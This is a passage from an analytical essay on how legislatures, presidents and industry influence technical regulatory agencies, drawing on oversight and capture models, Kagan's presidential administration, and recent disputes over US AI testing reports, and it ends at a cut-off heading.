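Legislators who hold few hearings still need to know when to punish an agency. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways of finding out, police patrols and fire alarms, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) summarize. On a police patrol, Congress itself looks for trouble by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field visits and holding hearings, which is direct but costly. With fire alarms, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies on its behalf, for example by giving them access to information, and then waits for complaints.

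Relying on complaints as fire alarms saves legislators much effort. Committee members don't need to understand crash testing if every carmaker with a grievance will call them. Weingast and Moran rely on the same idea when they write that members of Congress judge a programme by listening to their constituents rather than by studying it. This idea also explains how overseers who know almost nothing about an agency's work could still strongly affect it.

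A complaint has no effect, though, until a legislator acts on it. The chance of punishment, q, is therefore the chance that somebody complains multiplied by the chance that an overseer responds to the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers had learned much about the rules through which Congress controls agencies, but far less about why individual legislators decide to intervene.

An organised group is better placed both to follow an agency's work and to take a complaint to Congress. Suppose that a safety finding would cost one manufacturer $20 million and be worth $5 to each of 10 million customers, or $50 million in all. Following the agency's work and taking a complaint to Congress costs $100,000. The manufacturer will pay that to stop the finding, but no customer will pay it to protect a $5 benefit. The committee therefore hears only from the manufacturer, even though the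 customers together have more at stake.

Technical agencies have a further problem, because complaints depend on what people can see. A firm notices a damaging report about its product and is likely to complain, and it may know about the report before publication if it supplied the data. Customers do not notice a report that never appeared, so an agency can usually avoid complaints by staying silent.

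q therefore differs between findings. If publishing against a well-connected manufacturer carries a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 40, only agencies that value publishing at more than 4 will do it. If the finding concerns scattered small traders who would get an overseer's attention one time in a hundred, the threshold is 0.4, and all ten agencies in the earlier example publish. An agency facing these odds would look strict with small firms and lenient with large ones, even if nobody in it sympathized with large firms.

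Consumer groups, trade unions and rival firms can complain too, and a competitor has good reason to tell Congress that an agency was too lenient with the market leader. The bias may be much weaker when firms in an industry have conflicting interests, and it is probably strongest when a finding hurts every firm in the industry.

### Political spending as a warning

An agency that wants to avoid trouble has to guess which firms would cause it. Gordon and Hafer (2005) argue in *Flexing Muscle* that firms spend heavily on politics partly to show the agency that they are willing to fight its decisions in front of politicians.

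Their formal model is more complex, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how spending can work as a signal:

1. Two power companies are each breaking a safety rule. Complying would cost Company A $10 million and Company B $3 million, but the agency cannot tell which company is which.
2. If the agency inspects a company, it finds the problem and orders a repair. The company can get the order overturned by taking the matter to politicians, which costs $6 million. Company A would fight, because $6 million is less than $10 million. Company B would make the repair.
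3. The agency likes issuing orders that companies obey, and it badly wants to avoid a political fight. It would therefore prefer to inspect Company B and leave Company A alone.
4. Before the agency decides, each company can spend money on politics where the agency can see it. Escaping inspection would save Company A the $6 million cost of a fight, but would save Company B only the $3 million cost of the repair.
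5. Company A spends $4 million. It would not be worth Company B's while to copy this, so the agency can safely infer that a company spending $4 million is one that would fight. It inspects only Company B.

Company B makes its repair and Company A does not. This matches Gordon and Hafer's main prediction, that large political donors comply less than small ones but the agency monitors the large donors less. An inspectorate that cared only about safety would monitor the less compliant firms more.

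In this example, the agency gave way because it saw Company A's money going to politicians and concluded that they would intervene if the company asked. Company A never had to ask, so no politician did anything for it. A journalist looking for a favour in return for the money, such as an angry letter from a senator or a cut in the agency's budget, would find nothing.

Gordon and Hafer also predict that firms with problems the public can see will reduce their political spending. This may be because the agency doesn't need an inspection to discover a fault that everyone already knows about, and can hardly ignore it. In the example, Company A's $4 million would then no longer get the agency to leave it alone.

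They tested both predictions on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects American nuclear power plants. For 63 privately operated plants, they compared the commission's inspection records with the political spending of each plant's parent company. They report strong evidence for the prediction about monitoring and compliance, and qualified support for the one about visible problems.

This is better evidence of capture by threat than the FTC study, because it includes both the firms' money and the agency's conduct. Big spenders might be inspected more lightly because companies with money for politics also have money for maintenance. But such companies would comply more than others, whereas the model predicts that they comply less. A more serious problem is that companies choose how much to spend. A company that expects trouble with inspectors for some other reason may spend more on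 politics as a result, and it can be hard to separate the two statistically. The number of independent spenders is also probably well below 63, since one parent company can own several plants.

In Gordon and Hafer's model, a firm has to spend money where the agency will see it, but in Chamon and Kaplan's work, a powerful group may spend very little. Both could be true, since legislators fear an opponent who is rich, while agencies fear one who will persist in litigation.

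For an agency that tests products, choosing what to test is the equivalent of an inspection. A testing body with thirty staff cannot examine everything, and it can avoid a quarrel by examining something else. It then has no finding to suppress and no draft to leak. If influence works at this stage, it will be even harder to detect than when it softens a report.

Some companies do more than signal. In October 1999, during the US Justice Department's antitrust suit against Microsoft, newspapers reported that the company had pushed Congress to cut the department's antitrust funding. Gordon and Hafer cite these reports. According to one headline, the news drew criticism, which suggests why a firm might prefer a quieter warning.

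### When a firm goes over the agency's head

Firms that want a better decision from an agency can lobby the agency or its overseers. *Making Friends in Hostile Environments* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) examines when lobbying the overseers works better. It opens with a remark by Senator Tom Daschle about a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, had proposed. Daschle said the commission's chairman was disappointed that the firms opposing the rule had not come to talk to the commission about it and were instead putting their resources into legislation to limit its authority.

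The model places everyone's preferred policy on a line. The agency makes a ruling, which stands unless the House and the Senate both pass a law replacing it and the president signs that law. Of these three, take the two whose positions are furthest apart. A ruling anywhere between them is safe, because any change would make at least one of them worse off, and that one would block it. If the ruling lies outside this range, all three would prefer something closer to the middle, so they could agree on a law to replace it.

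The firm's best target depends on the agency's position. In the table below, the firm wants a policy of 10, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Agency's position | House | Senate | President | Agency | Ruling without lobbying | Firm's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between its overseers | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | The agency |
| Friendlier to the firm than any overseer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | The president, the friendliest overseer |
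| More hostile to the firm than any overseer | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | The House, the most hostile overseer |

When the agency's preferred policy lies between those of Congress and the president, the agency can rule as it likes, so the firm should lobby the agency. Now suppose the agency is friendlier to the firm than its overseers are. On a scale where higher numbers favor the firm, the agency prefers 8 but rules at 6, because Congress and the president would overturn anything higher. Lobbying this agency would waste money because it already agrees with the firm. The firm should instead persuade the president to accept 7, which would let the agency rule at 7.

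In the last row, a hostile agency would like to rule at 1 but settles for 3, because at 3 the House will block any law kinder to the firm. The Senate and the president would already support such a law, so further effort to influence them achieves nothing. The firm has to influence the House, the overseer least favorable to it. If the firm gets the House to accept 4, the agency must move to 4 or see Congress overturn its ruling.

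In all three cases the agency anticipates what its overseers would do, and Congress never passes a law. This is anticipatory compliance again, and here the agency fears a change in the law. Holburn and Vanden Bergh mention budget cuts, hearings and refusal to reappoint a regulator as other punishments that would have a similar effect.

The model also explains why an overseer would punish an agency on a firm's behalf, which the theory of capture by threat did not. The firm gives politicians something they want, such as campaign money or useful information. In exchange, they support a policy somewhat different from the one they would have chosen, and they threaten the agency. The firm usually can't reward regulators directly, since most are appointees who aren't allowed to accept its money, so it has little to offer them except information. Politicians are less willing to trade when voters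 care about the issue, and they won't trade at all if voters care enough.

We can therefore expect firms to go to politicians more often after a change of government, when the agency's leaders are still the previous government's appointees and may stand outside the range of their new overseers. For the same reason, firms should do so more often where power changes hands frequently. They should also do so more often where voters elect the regulators, because elected regulators tend to favour consumers more strongly than governors and legislatures do.

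Holburn and Vanden Bergh illustrate the last prediction with electricity companies, which state commissions regulate. Voters elect the commissioners in about ten states, and politicians appoint them in the others. In 2002, electricity companies supplied an average of 1.95% of the campaign money for state lower house candidates in states with elected commissioners, compared with 1.00% in the other states. The figures were 1.46% and 0.91% for state senate candidates, and 0.63% and 0.28% for candidates for governor. The differences in 2000 went the same way, although the state senate difference was tiny (1.32% against 1.21%). The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups of states.

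The other illustration comes from New Jersey, where Democrats won the governorship and a majority in the lower house in 2001, while the senate split evenly. Republican appointees still ran the utilities board. The model implies that the companies should have turned to the senate, probably the overseer closest to them, and the senate's share of their contributions did rise from 45% to 83%. But the sums are very small. The companies' giving to senate candidates rose only from $17,483 to $19,908, and most of the shift happened because they cut their giving to the lower house from $21,257 to $4,100. They may have been targeting the senate, or they may just have stopped giving to lower-house members who no longer had any use for them.

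*Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016), a later study of the same industry, found that companies gave more to politicians when they faced more opposition at the agency, especially if regulators were close to reappointment.

The model fits rules better than it fits findings. Congress can replace one limit on electricity prices with another, but it can't change a car's crash test result by passing a law. It can tell the agency to stop testing, remove the legal consequences of a bad result, or take away the agency's funding. A technical agency therefore has less reason to fear that its overseers will correct a single finding, and more reason to fear that they will punish the whole agency. This makes L larger, but it may also make q smaller, because even overseers who dislike a report may hesitate to close the laboratory.

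### Presidents, ministers and legislatures

A firm's influence works differently through a legislature than through a president or minister, because a legislature rarely knows about a report until the agency publishes it. The legislature can then complain, investigate and cut the budget, so it influences the report mainly through the agency's fear of these responses. A president's appointees or a minister may see the draft and can act on it before publication. A superior with the authority to stop publication can do so even if the agency values publishing at 100 and fears nothing. The condition v > q × L then no longer decides the outcome, and the firm's influence takes the form of an override.

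Legislatures also act slowly and more or less in public. They can usually cut an agency's funding only in the annual budget, and somebody has to propose and defend the cut. A minister, by contrast, can give an instruction in an afternoon. The executive is therefore probably more likely than the legislature to punish an agency, but the legislature's punishments are probably larger. The executive's may be as small as an unwelcome transfer or an extra layer of review.

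Because of this difference, counting punishments can mislead an observer about the strength of the pressure. Suppose again that there are ten agencies, and that the legislature threatens a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 40. As before, four agencies stay silent and overseers punish an average of 0.6 agencies. Now suppose that the executive threatens an eight-in-ten chance of a loss of 5. The threshold is still 4, so the same four agencies stay silent, but the average number of punishments rises to 4.8. Someone counting punishments would think the executive's pressure was eight times as strong, although it silences the same number of agencies. The count could also understate the executive's pressure, because people outside the agency may not hear about an unwelcome transfer.

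Whether a subcommittee or the president is the easier route for a firm depends on whom it knows. A subcommittee has a handful of members, and some of them may represent the towns where the firm has its factories. Weingast and Moran warn that such committees can be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole, which helps a firm that is popular with their members. A president answers to a national electorate and hears from the firm's opponents too. But a firm that wins over a president needs fewer other allies, at least for anything the president can do without a new law.

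In a parliamentary system the choice is simpler, because the cabinet normally controls the majority that passes the laws. Holburn and Vanden Bergh represent such a government as a single point on their line, so the agency has no safe range in which to rule as it likes. Lobbying the agency achieves little unless the firm also has the government's support, so they expect regulated firms to concentrate more on politicians in countries such as Britain and Canada than in the United States. They suggest that this may also explain why British firms tend to cooperate with the government while American firms fight it. A British firm that obstructs the governing party has no other institution to protect it, whereas an American firm can quarrel with the House if it has a sympathetic agency.

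A tradition of civil service independence can weaken this prediction. Britain has a strong tradition of professional independence, which in practice makes it hard for ministers to impose their wishes every time, whereas Holburn and Vanden Bergh describe the Canadian bureaucracy as more politicised. Where the tradition is strong, a firm has more reason to lobby the agency directly.

The two routes also differ in how long their effects last. A later president or minister can quickly release a report that an earlier one held back. A statute that removes an agency's power to test something stays in force until a new majority repeals it. A firm that objects to a whole line of research will want the statute. But a firm with a faulty product may only need a minister to hold back the finding until it has sold its stock.

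## The case that political override is democratic control

Voters elect presidents and legislators to direct the government, including the unelected scientists in its testing laboratories. The theory of capture by threat treats an overseer's power mainly as something that a firm can exploit. On the democratic view, an override is usually a proper use of that power, and the greater concern is an agency that no elected official can overrule.

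### Choices that experts cannot make for everyone

Suppose a road safety agency has $10 million left to spend. It can test child seats, which its engineers expect to save 8 small children, or lorry brakes, which they expect to save 12 people, mostly adult drivers. The engineers can estimate both numbers, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether the larger group should come before the children. It is hard to see why a democracy should leave that choice to them.

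The best-known defence of this position is Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001). Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, was then a law professor who had worked on domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House. She argues that agency experts have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make the value judgements behind most policy. Even a dispute that looks factual may be about values. For example, experts and the public often rank risks differently, and scholars disagree about whether the public has misunderstood the facts or cares about other things. Where people's values do differ, Kagan thinks politics should settle the matter.

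A single agency is also badly placed to set priorities for the whole government, because it cannot compare the risks it handles with those other agencies handle and has little interest in doing so. A president can make that comparison, and can also resolve the confusion when more than a dozen agencies share a subject, as they did with energy policy.

Kagan does not believe that an agency would follow the science if the president left it alone. Its decisions might instead reflect lobbying, pressure from Congress or a wish to protect its own jurisdiction. Without the president, power passes to appointed officials, permanent staff, interest group leaders and congressional committees, all of them less closely tied to national opinion. Her argument depends mostly on this comparison. She admits that winning an election doesn't prove that voters support the winner's views on regulation. But a president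 who wants a second term, or wants a chosen successor to win, has a continuing reason to care what the general public thinks.

Kagan's argument also depends on how a president exercises control. Ronald Reagan's budget office reviewed major regulations, usually in confidence. Clinton kept the review but also issued public directives to agencies and announced the results as his own. Kagan prefers Clinton's approach because people then know whom to praise or blame.

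### The constitutional argument for a single executive

A stronger version of the argument is that the Constitution requires presidential control. Chief Justice John Roberts restated it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who cannot do all the work and so needs deputies. James Madison told the First Congress in 1789 that the power to dismiss them preserved a "chain of dependence", in which even the lowest officers depend on the president and the president depends on the community. Alexander Hamilton had warned that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

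Roberts added that protecting officials from the president does not take them out of politics, since it tends to make them more dependent on Congress. He cited Kagan's article in support. Kagan joined Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which was consistent with her article. In 2001 she accepted that Congress could shield agencies from the president, and argued only that courts should usually assume it had not done so when it gave a job to an ordinary executive department. Someone can generally favour presidential control and still think Congress may sometimes choose otherwise. Sotomayor's dissent offers one reason for Congress to do so, which is that a president can use an unprotected agency to punish enemies and do favours for allies.

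The constitutional argument fits a testing laboratory less well than the Federal Trade Commission, which writes binding rules and sues companies. Roberts did not settle the outer limits of executive power, and he cited an older case that had set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But a laboratory inside an ordinary department already answers to the president through the department's secretary, so the distinction may matter little in practice.

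President Trump had already applied the same reasoning in an executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) that February. The order required independent regulatory agencies to send significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, before publishing them. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It also required the White House budget office to set performance standards for the heads of these agencies, and made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on every executive branch employee.

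None of this authorises anyone to change a test result. The provision on money comes closest to affecting the agencies' findings, because it lets the budget office adjust how it releases an agency's funds and block spending on a particular project where the law allows. An official could use that power to move money from a weak programme to a better one, or to end a study that had begun producing awkward results. The order does not require the budget office to announce or explain such a decision.

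### Central review of captured agencies

Override may also be a remedy when an industry has already captured an agency. The law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz make this case in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. They defend OIRA because it handles regulations on every subject. A chemical company that deals with the same small agency every month can expect to benefit repeatedly from a friendship there, but the same effort at OIRA would help it less. Livermore and Revesz are not persuaded that OIRA strengthens democratic control, since its reviewers are often career civil servants checking the work of political appointees.

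Other features of the review also help. OIRA asks several agencies for their views, so officials with different interests see each proposal. It uses cost-benefit analysis, which has professional standards and counts effects on people who have no lobbyist. Livermore and Revesz (2013) note in *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* that OIRA's directors have traditionally come from universities rather than interest groups. Livermore (2014) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* that settled methods for cost-benefit analysis also preserve some of an agency's autonomy, presumably because a reviewer cannot easily reject an analysis that follows them.

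The argument seems sound for an industry with many small matters before one agency. It is weaker for a firm with one regulation worth billions, which would find it worth the effort to win over either office. A group that won over the central reviewer could also influence many agencies at once. Kagan thinks that whether the White House or an agency is easier to capture depends on the issue, the group and the agency. She cites critics who complained that reviewers under Reagan and George H. W. Bush consistently tried to make environmental rules less strict. Under Clinton, though, presidential control mostly promoted regulation, so that bias is not built into central control.

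In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), Livermore and Revesz identify a more lasting defect, which is that OIRA reviews agencies' actions but largely ignores their inaction. They point out that special interests may want delay and weak rules as often as excessive ones. They propose that OIRA also examine petitions for new rules that agencies have refused or left unanswered. This would help with an agency that was too afraid to act, but only if somebody outside it knew enough to petition.

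A further problem for central review is that it relies on the technical agency's own data. A generalist can check whether a proposed brake standard would cost more than it saves, but has to use the agency's crash data. If someone has already softened that data, the cost-benefit analysis will be wrong however honestly the reviewer does it.

Override can also rein in an agency that exceeds its mandate. If Congress sets up a laboratory to test brakes and its director starts campaigning for lower speed limits, a minister should be able to stop the campaign. But presidents sometimes push agencies too far. Clinton's White House had taken up tobacco as its own cause, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco regulation. Kagan argues that courts should review an action a president ordered just as they would if the agency had thought of it.

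### When voters cannot see the instruction

A president's election makes an instruction democratic only if voters can find out about it. Kagan largely agrees. She writes that when presidential supervision stays hidden, the president "will have greater freedom to play to parochial interests". She hoped attention on the presidency would make such supervision hard to hide.

That hope looks optimistic. The law professors Farber and O'Connell describe how the Food and Drug Administration came to propose food safety rules. Only the agency's publication of the proposals was visible to administrative law, and it mattered less than the White House's role, which was less public and outside judicial oversight. The US government's voluntary framework for testing AI models is a more extreme case. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House announced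 in August 2026 that the framework was ready, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Voters can object to the secrecy, but they can't judge the framework itself without seeing it.

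Even a public instruction may escape notice. Suppose that softening one safety report is worth $200 million to a manufacturer, and that only one voter in 10,000 would change their vote over it. The president loses very little by agreeing, and the manufacturer can offer a lot in return. Kagan concedes that a single regulatory issue usually has little effect on a president's standing, and that a president may then give overriding weight to a narrow group. The problem is probably worse for technical findings than for most regulatory issues, because few people follow them. Shapiro, in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, calls political accountability a "Maginot Line" for the people whom regulation protects, after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He is writing about agencies that fail to issue rules, which gives the public even less to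 notice.

Defenders of presidential control can reply that control by a congressional subcommittee would be worse. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to prefer the president to the subcommittee, but it doesn't show that either should be able to soften an agency's report.

Critics also object that presidential control can discount expertise. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021), a reply to Kagan, points out that nobody in the White House knows as much about air pollution as the agency's experts. Bressman (2003) argues more generally that accountability to a president cannot by itself make an agency's decisions legitimate, since a president with a large majority can still make an arbitrary decision.

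The prospect of suppression may do damage before there is any finding to suppress. Suppose a difficult study takes a team of scientists 6 units of effort and has an even chance of discovering something. If a published discovery is worth 20 units to them, the study is worth 10 on average and they do it. If overseers hide half of all discoveries, the average falls to 5 and the team doesn't start. The overseers then lose even the discoveries they would have welcomed.

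Altering some findings also makes the accurate ones less credible. Suppose an agency tests 100 products and finds 20 dangerous, and an overseer changes the reports on 10 of those 20 to say they are safe. The agency now rates 90 products as safe, and one in nine of those ratings is false. Buyers who learn of this but don't know which ratings are false have reason to distrust all 90, including the 80 that went to makers of safe products.

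### Redirecting work and suppressing findings

Most of this dispute turns on one distinction. Changing what an agency studies is different from changing, hiding or punishing what it has found.

The argument from democracy strongly supports the first of these powers. Elected officials should decide whether to test child seats or lorry brakes, because that is a question about what matters, and they should also decide what to do about the results. A minister who reads that a child seat fails in 4 crashes out of 100 and decides that a ban would cost too much has not overruled the science. Voters can read the same report and disagree with her.

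The argument does not extend to the number 4. How often the seat fails is a fact, not a value judgement, so an election gives a minister no authority over it. Voters also need the number to judge the minister. If she can hide it, they cannot hold her responsible, and that accountability was the reason for giving her control. Kagan similarly sees "no good reason for a President to displace or ignore purely scientific determinations", and worries that doing so would damage the effectiveness and legitimacy of the process.

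She also expected such interference to be rare, because presidents and their staff seldom know or care enough about technical matters. That is probably true of most findings, but it is less reassuring about the few that matter to a powerful firm, since the firm will supply both the knowledge and the motive.

Many reports mix facts with values. "The seat fails in 4 crashes out of 100" is a finding, but "the seat is unsafe" also depends on how much risk people should accept. Kagan would give presidents a strong role in such judgements, especially when the evidence is uncertain. An overseer can therefore reasonably set the threshold for "unsafe", preferably before the results arrive, but should leave the reported failure rate unchanged.

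Findings can also be wrong, and an agency's staff may slant them. An overseer who suspects this can ask for an outside review or publish a rebuttal next to the original, so that readers can compare the two versions. Dismissing the scientist who wrote the report gives readers nothing to compare. It also warns the rest of the staff to be careful next time, which is how capture by threat works.

An overseer can suppress findings by redirecting an agency's work. Cancelling a study a week before its results are due is, on paper, only a change in priorities. A useful test is whether the overseer would have given the same order if the early results had pointed the other way. Outsiders can't be certain, but the timing of the order often gives some indication.

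### Four marks of a legitimate override

Outsiders can rarely observe an overseer's motive, so it helps to look for things that they can observe. Four marks follow fairly directly from the arguments on both sides:

- Public order. The overseer gives the instruction openly, so that voters know who gave it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the AI Safety Institute's new role in June 2025 had this mark, whatever one thinks of the role.
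- Stated reason. The overseer explains the order in enough detail for others to check. Shapiro wants judges to demand fuller explanations from agencies that fail to act, and the same demand makes sense for an overseer who stops them from acting.
- General application. The order covers a whole class of products or firms. Kagan worried that "personal favors and vendettas" were most likely when government action singled out particular people and firms, and she had serious doubts about presidents directing lawsuits against companies such as Microsoft.
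- Findings left intact. Whatever the agency has already found stays as its staff wrote it, and the order does not hide it or punish them for it.

In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory charges 200 batteries from the country's best-selling electric scooter, and 6 catch fire. The minister responsible wants the laboratory to do something else, and she could go about it in two ways.

| Mark | She publishes an order | She phones the director |
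|---|---|---|
| Public order | Yes, on the ministry's website | No |
| Stated reason | School buses injure more children than scooters do | "Let's not rush this" |
| General application | Tests stop for every make of scooter | Only this maker's report waits |
| Findings left intact | The laboratory publishes the 6 fires | The draft stays in a drawer |

The published order is democratic control, even if it is a mistake. Anyone can look up the injury figures, and parents can decide whether they agree with the order. The phone call has none of the four marks, and even the minister's own party may never hear of it.

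She might also take a middle course and publish an order that stops all scooter tests, gives the same reason, and says the laboratory will not release unfinished reports. That order has three of the four marks, but the public still doesn't learn about the fires. The marks therefore shouldn't count equally. An order that hides a finding needs a much better justification than one that lacks a full explanation.

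The marks show only whether voters are in a position to object, and don't settle whether an interest group captured the agency. A minister may make the phone call out of loyalty to a local employer that never asked for help. Scooter makers may have lobbied hard for the published order, and if one firm sells nearly all the scooters, an order that covers every make in effect favours that firm. Proving capture still requires evidence of what the group did, as Carpenter and Moss insist.

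### Secrecy for national security

Secrecy for national security is a much harder case, because hiding a finding can sometimes protect the public. A detailed report on how well an AI model attacks a power station's computers could help an attacker. An overseer who blocks that report may be doing what voters would want.

Secrecy is still compatible with most of the marks. A government can announce that it will withhold a certain class of reports, and explain why, without revealing their contents. It can apply the rule to every developer, and to flattering results as well as embarrassing ones. It can also leave the scientists' full report unaltered, show it to someone who does not answer to the overseer, such as a congressional committee with security clearance, and publish a version without the dangerous details.

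In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the NIST centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. If their account is right, the public learned of the instruction from unnamed people rather than from an order, so the first mark is missing. National security is a plausible reason, but it is hard to check when it reaches the public this way. The instruction seems to cover leading models in general, which counts in its favour. However, if the centre published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after the instruction, the rule may be less general than it looks.

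The fourth mark is the hardest to judge. Stopping publication is different from rewriting results, and the centre's findings may still be unaltered. But its staff now report to the White House, according to ABC News, so the officials who decide what the public sees may also be directing the tests. The questions from Congress in August suggest that at least some members had not received an explanation. On these facts, the instruction looks worse than properly announced secrecy but better than the minister's phone call. It would be much easier to defend if a published rule set out what the centre must withhold and someone outside the executive could read the full reports.

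## The case that agencies with several overseers can resist

On the third view of overseers' power, agencies can often publish unwelcome findings because their overseers disagree with one another, know little about the work and have to give something up to intervene. A minister can phone a laboratory director to hold back a report without anyone else's consent, but most punishments of American agencies are harder to arrange. A legislator who wants to rewrite an agency's mandate has to win over colleagues, the other chamber and usually the president, and any of them may like the agency's work.

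All three obstacles lower q, the chance of punishment in the condition v > q × L. For example, an agency might value publishing at 6 (v) and stand to lose 40 if punished (L). If one overseer decides and has an even chance of punishing it, q × L is 20 and the agency keeps quiet. If three overseers must all agree, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, q falls to one in eight, q × L falls to 5, and the agency publishes.

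### Moe's criticism of congressional dominance

Weingast and Moran concluded that Congress controls agencies even when it seems to ignore them, a view scholars call "congressional dominance". In a 1987 article, *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that the power to punish an agency is not the same as control over it. Economists developed the theory of principals and agents largely to explain why it is difficult for one person (the principal) to control another (the agent) who does a job for them. Agents know more about the job than their principals do, and watching them takes time and money. In Moe's view, the theory of congressional dominance uses this framework but leaves out its main lesson, that control is difficult.

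Moe also objected that the theory left out everyone except Congress and the agency. He had studied the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between American employers and unions. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a page of student notes on his 1985 article about the board, models that link an agency only to Congress miss the many other forces that influence it. Wikisum's notes on a later article about the board warn against looking for any single body that controls the outcome.

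In 1969 President Nixon asked the American Bar Association to study the Federal Trade Commission, and he later appointed Miles Kirkpatrick, who had led the study, as the commission's chairman. The commission became much more active on consumer protection in those years. An analysis that measures only a Senate subcommittee's opinions could easily credit the subcommittee with a change that the president helped bring about.

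In *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989) later added the president to the theory, modeling policy implementation as a game among legislators, the chief executive and the agency. They accept that agencies operate with considerable independence in practice, but they distinguish an agency's authority to make decisions from its discretion to make ones that elected officials would not want. An agency could make every decision itself and still have no discretion if the people making the appointment chose someone who would decide as they wished.

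This is a good reply to the charge that an agency that looks independent must be out of control. Accepting it also means accepting much of Moe's other point, since control now belongs to Congress and the president together, and the two may disagree. In *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), Moe called the theory's progress "astonishing" but still complained that technical questions had pushed aside fundamental aspects of bureaucracy.

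An agency may therefore go unpunished because it obeys its overseers, because they do not care what it does, or because they dislike what it does but cannot agree on a punishment.

### Why overseers leave the work to each other

Overseers who agree with each other may still fail to control an agency, because each would rather another did the work. Investigating takes time that a legislator could spend raising money or helping constituents. Committees also keep track of each other's investigations, so one committee's findings tend to reach the others. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative overseers in this position. Both want the agency to do its project cheaply, but only the agency knows how much of the cost it could have avoided.

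Suppose the truth about the agency's costs is worth 200 to each of two committees. An investigation has an even chance of discovering it, and whatever one committee learns, the other learns too. One investigation is therefore worth 100 to each committee. If it costs 110, neither committee will pay for it alone, although it is worth 200 to the two together.

Better methods of investigation can reduce the chance that anyone discovers the truth. If an investigation costs only 49, both committees will investigate, because the second investigation raises the chance of discovery from 50% to 75%, which is worth 50 to the committee that conducts it. Now suppose that better methods raise each investigation's chance of success to 60%. A second investigation would raise the chance of discovery from 60% to 84%, which is worth 48, so one committee stops investigating and the chance of discovery falls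 from 75% to 60%.

Clinton et al. (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus and found that the more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence Congress had over it relative to the president. That supports the claim that overseers get in each other's way. But the study compares Congress with the president, so the influence that Congress loses may go to the White House and leave the agency no freer.

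A firm can also do some of the work a legislator needs to do to intervene. Hall and Miler treat lobbying as a subsidy to overseers who already sympathise with the lobbying group. For example, a senator might think a challenge to a safety report is worth 6 units of staff time, but need 10 to understand the report and write a convincing letter. If the firm's lobbyists do 5 units of that work, the senator will send the letter without having changed their mind. Groups on the other side can subsidise their own allies, who may then defend the agency, but scattered customers seldom have lobbyists.

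An agency that escapes its overseers for these reasons isn't necessarily serving the public, because the committees' neglect protects wasteful managers as much as honest scientists. In Gailmard's model, the agency uses its freedom to avoid the effort of cutting costs.

### Congress and industry as rival principals

Overseers also compete with the industry for a regulator's loyalty. *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators* (Spiller, 1990) treats Congress and the regulated industry as two principals of the same regulator. Congress can offer a budget and a salary, and the industry can offer a well-paid job later. The two want different decisions, and the regulator cares about both sets of rewards, so the regulator's decision falls somewhere between what each wants.

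The subtitle of Spiller's article ends with "Let Them Be Bribed". The "bribes" are mostly lawful, and Brezis (1997) cites Spiller when discussing the jobs that regulators hope to get from the firms they regulate. A government can block this reward by making former regulators wait before they join the industry, but Spiller's subtitle suggests why Congress might not want to. People who expect a good job afterwards will work for the government for less, so Congress gets back some of what the industry pays.

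In a simplified example with invented numbers, a good candidate will accept the regulator's job only if it is worth 100 in total. If the hope of an industry job is worth 30, the government can pay a salary of 70 instead of 100. If Congress judges that the regulator's leniency does 20 units of harm, it gains 10 by allowing the industry job. If the harm is 50, Congress loses 20 by allowing it and would do better to ban it.

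The same reasoning doesn't apply to threats. They make the job less attractive, so the public has to pay a good candidate more and still gets the leniency. A government might sensibly let some officials take industry jobs later, but it has no similar reason to tolerate intimidation.

In *Buy, Lobby or Sue*, Spiller and Liao (2006) call complete congressional dominance of agencies a "corner solution", an extreme result that requires a particular combination of views in the legislature and the executive. They cite Spiller's 1990 article as evidence that Congress's decisions on agency budgets do not reach that extreme. When different parties hold Congress and the presidency, agencies do not always do what Congress wants, so a firm that pays for influence over legislators may waste its money.

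The strategy seems to work in some places. Spiller and Liao cite research by de Figueiredo and Edwards on American state commissions that set what telephone companies pay to connect to each other's networks. The commissions' decisions closely matched the campaign contributions that established companies and new entrants gave to key legislators.

A more basic problem is that Congress and the industry may not be rivals. *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* calls the usual picture of a captured agency and a public-spirited legislature naive, because agencies are generally eager to please, or at least appease, the committees that oversee and fund them. If a firm has won over those committees, the regulator hears the same demand from the committees and the firm.

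### Three overseers on one scale

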